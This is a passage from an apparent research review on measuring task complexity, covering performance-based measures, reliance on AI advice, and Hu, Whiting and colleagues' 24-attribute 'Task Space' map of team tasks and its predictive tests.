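But this brings back the circularity that Wood tried to avoid, and the result depends on who took part and under what rules. If average discussion time were the measure, the cases that scored lowest on the cancer checklist would be almost as complex as the highest-scoring ones in the American hospital, but far less complex than them in Britain. Errors and times can also rank cases differently. If officers spend three minutes on one file and get it wrong 10% of the time, and spend one minute on another and get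 it wrong 30% of the time, the first is more complex by time and the second by errors.

Performance is more useful when researchers treat it as performance rather than as a measure of complexity. They can measure how often one group of people gets each case right without AI, then test whether that predicts how a different group uses advice on the same cases. This avoids circularity because the accuracy scores come from different people than the behavior they are used to predict. It also provides the unaided accuracy needed to judge whether people rely on the AI too much. The scores measure difficulty for people like those in the first group.

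The most ambitious alternative to a single number is to describe tasks by many attributes. In *The Task Space* (2026), Hu, Whiting and colleagues did this for research on teams. They collected 102 tasks from published experiments and had 121 trained online workers rate them on 23 questions, such as whether a task has an objectively correct answer and whether a group can usefully split it into parts. The researchers rated a 24th attribute themselves. Each task is then a point in a 24-dimensional space, and the distance between two points shows how different the tasks are.

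Hu and colleagues treat complexity as a feature of a particular version of a task rather than as one of the 24 dimensions. A problem about assigning students to rooms, for example, can involve six students or sixty. For their experiment, they built 20 tasks at low, medium and high complexity, which 1,231 people did alone or in groups of three or six.

As complexity increased, groups' advantage over the average individual grew in the room assignment problem but shrank in Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions. The researchers made each task more complex in a different way, so "high" complexity may not have meant the same thing in both. Either way, no one could have predicted from the complexity level alone whether a group would help more or less.

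Hu and colleagues fitted statistical models to 15 of the tasks and used them to predict how groups would compare with their best individual member on the other five. The model that used all 24 attributes had a typical error of 0.28, compared with 0.37 for a model that used only the level of complexity, the size of the group and the task's category in a traditional classification. The second model did no better than predicting the average every time. The most important attribute was whether people could show that an answer was correct.

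That attribute could matter for AI advice too, since the experiments with mazes and biographies suggest that explanations help most when people can verify the answer. But the map's ratings are subjective, several of its questions overlap, and it was tested on only five new tasks. The tasks also come from laboratories, where they are short and have clear goals. It is hard to tell which attribute is responsible for a difference, because there are 24 attributes and only 20 tasks, and the researchers chose among existing tasks instead of varying the attributes one at a time.

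Researchers building a similar map for AI-assisted decisions would need ratings of many different tasks, people's decisions on each task with and without the AI's advice, and the AI's accuracy on each task. Without the accuracy data, they couldn't tell whether people relied heavily on the AI for some tasks just because it was usually right on them.
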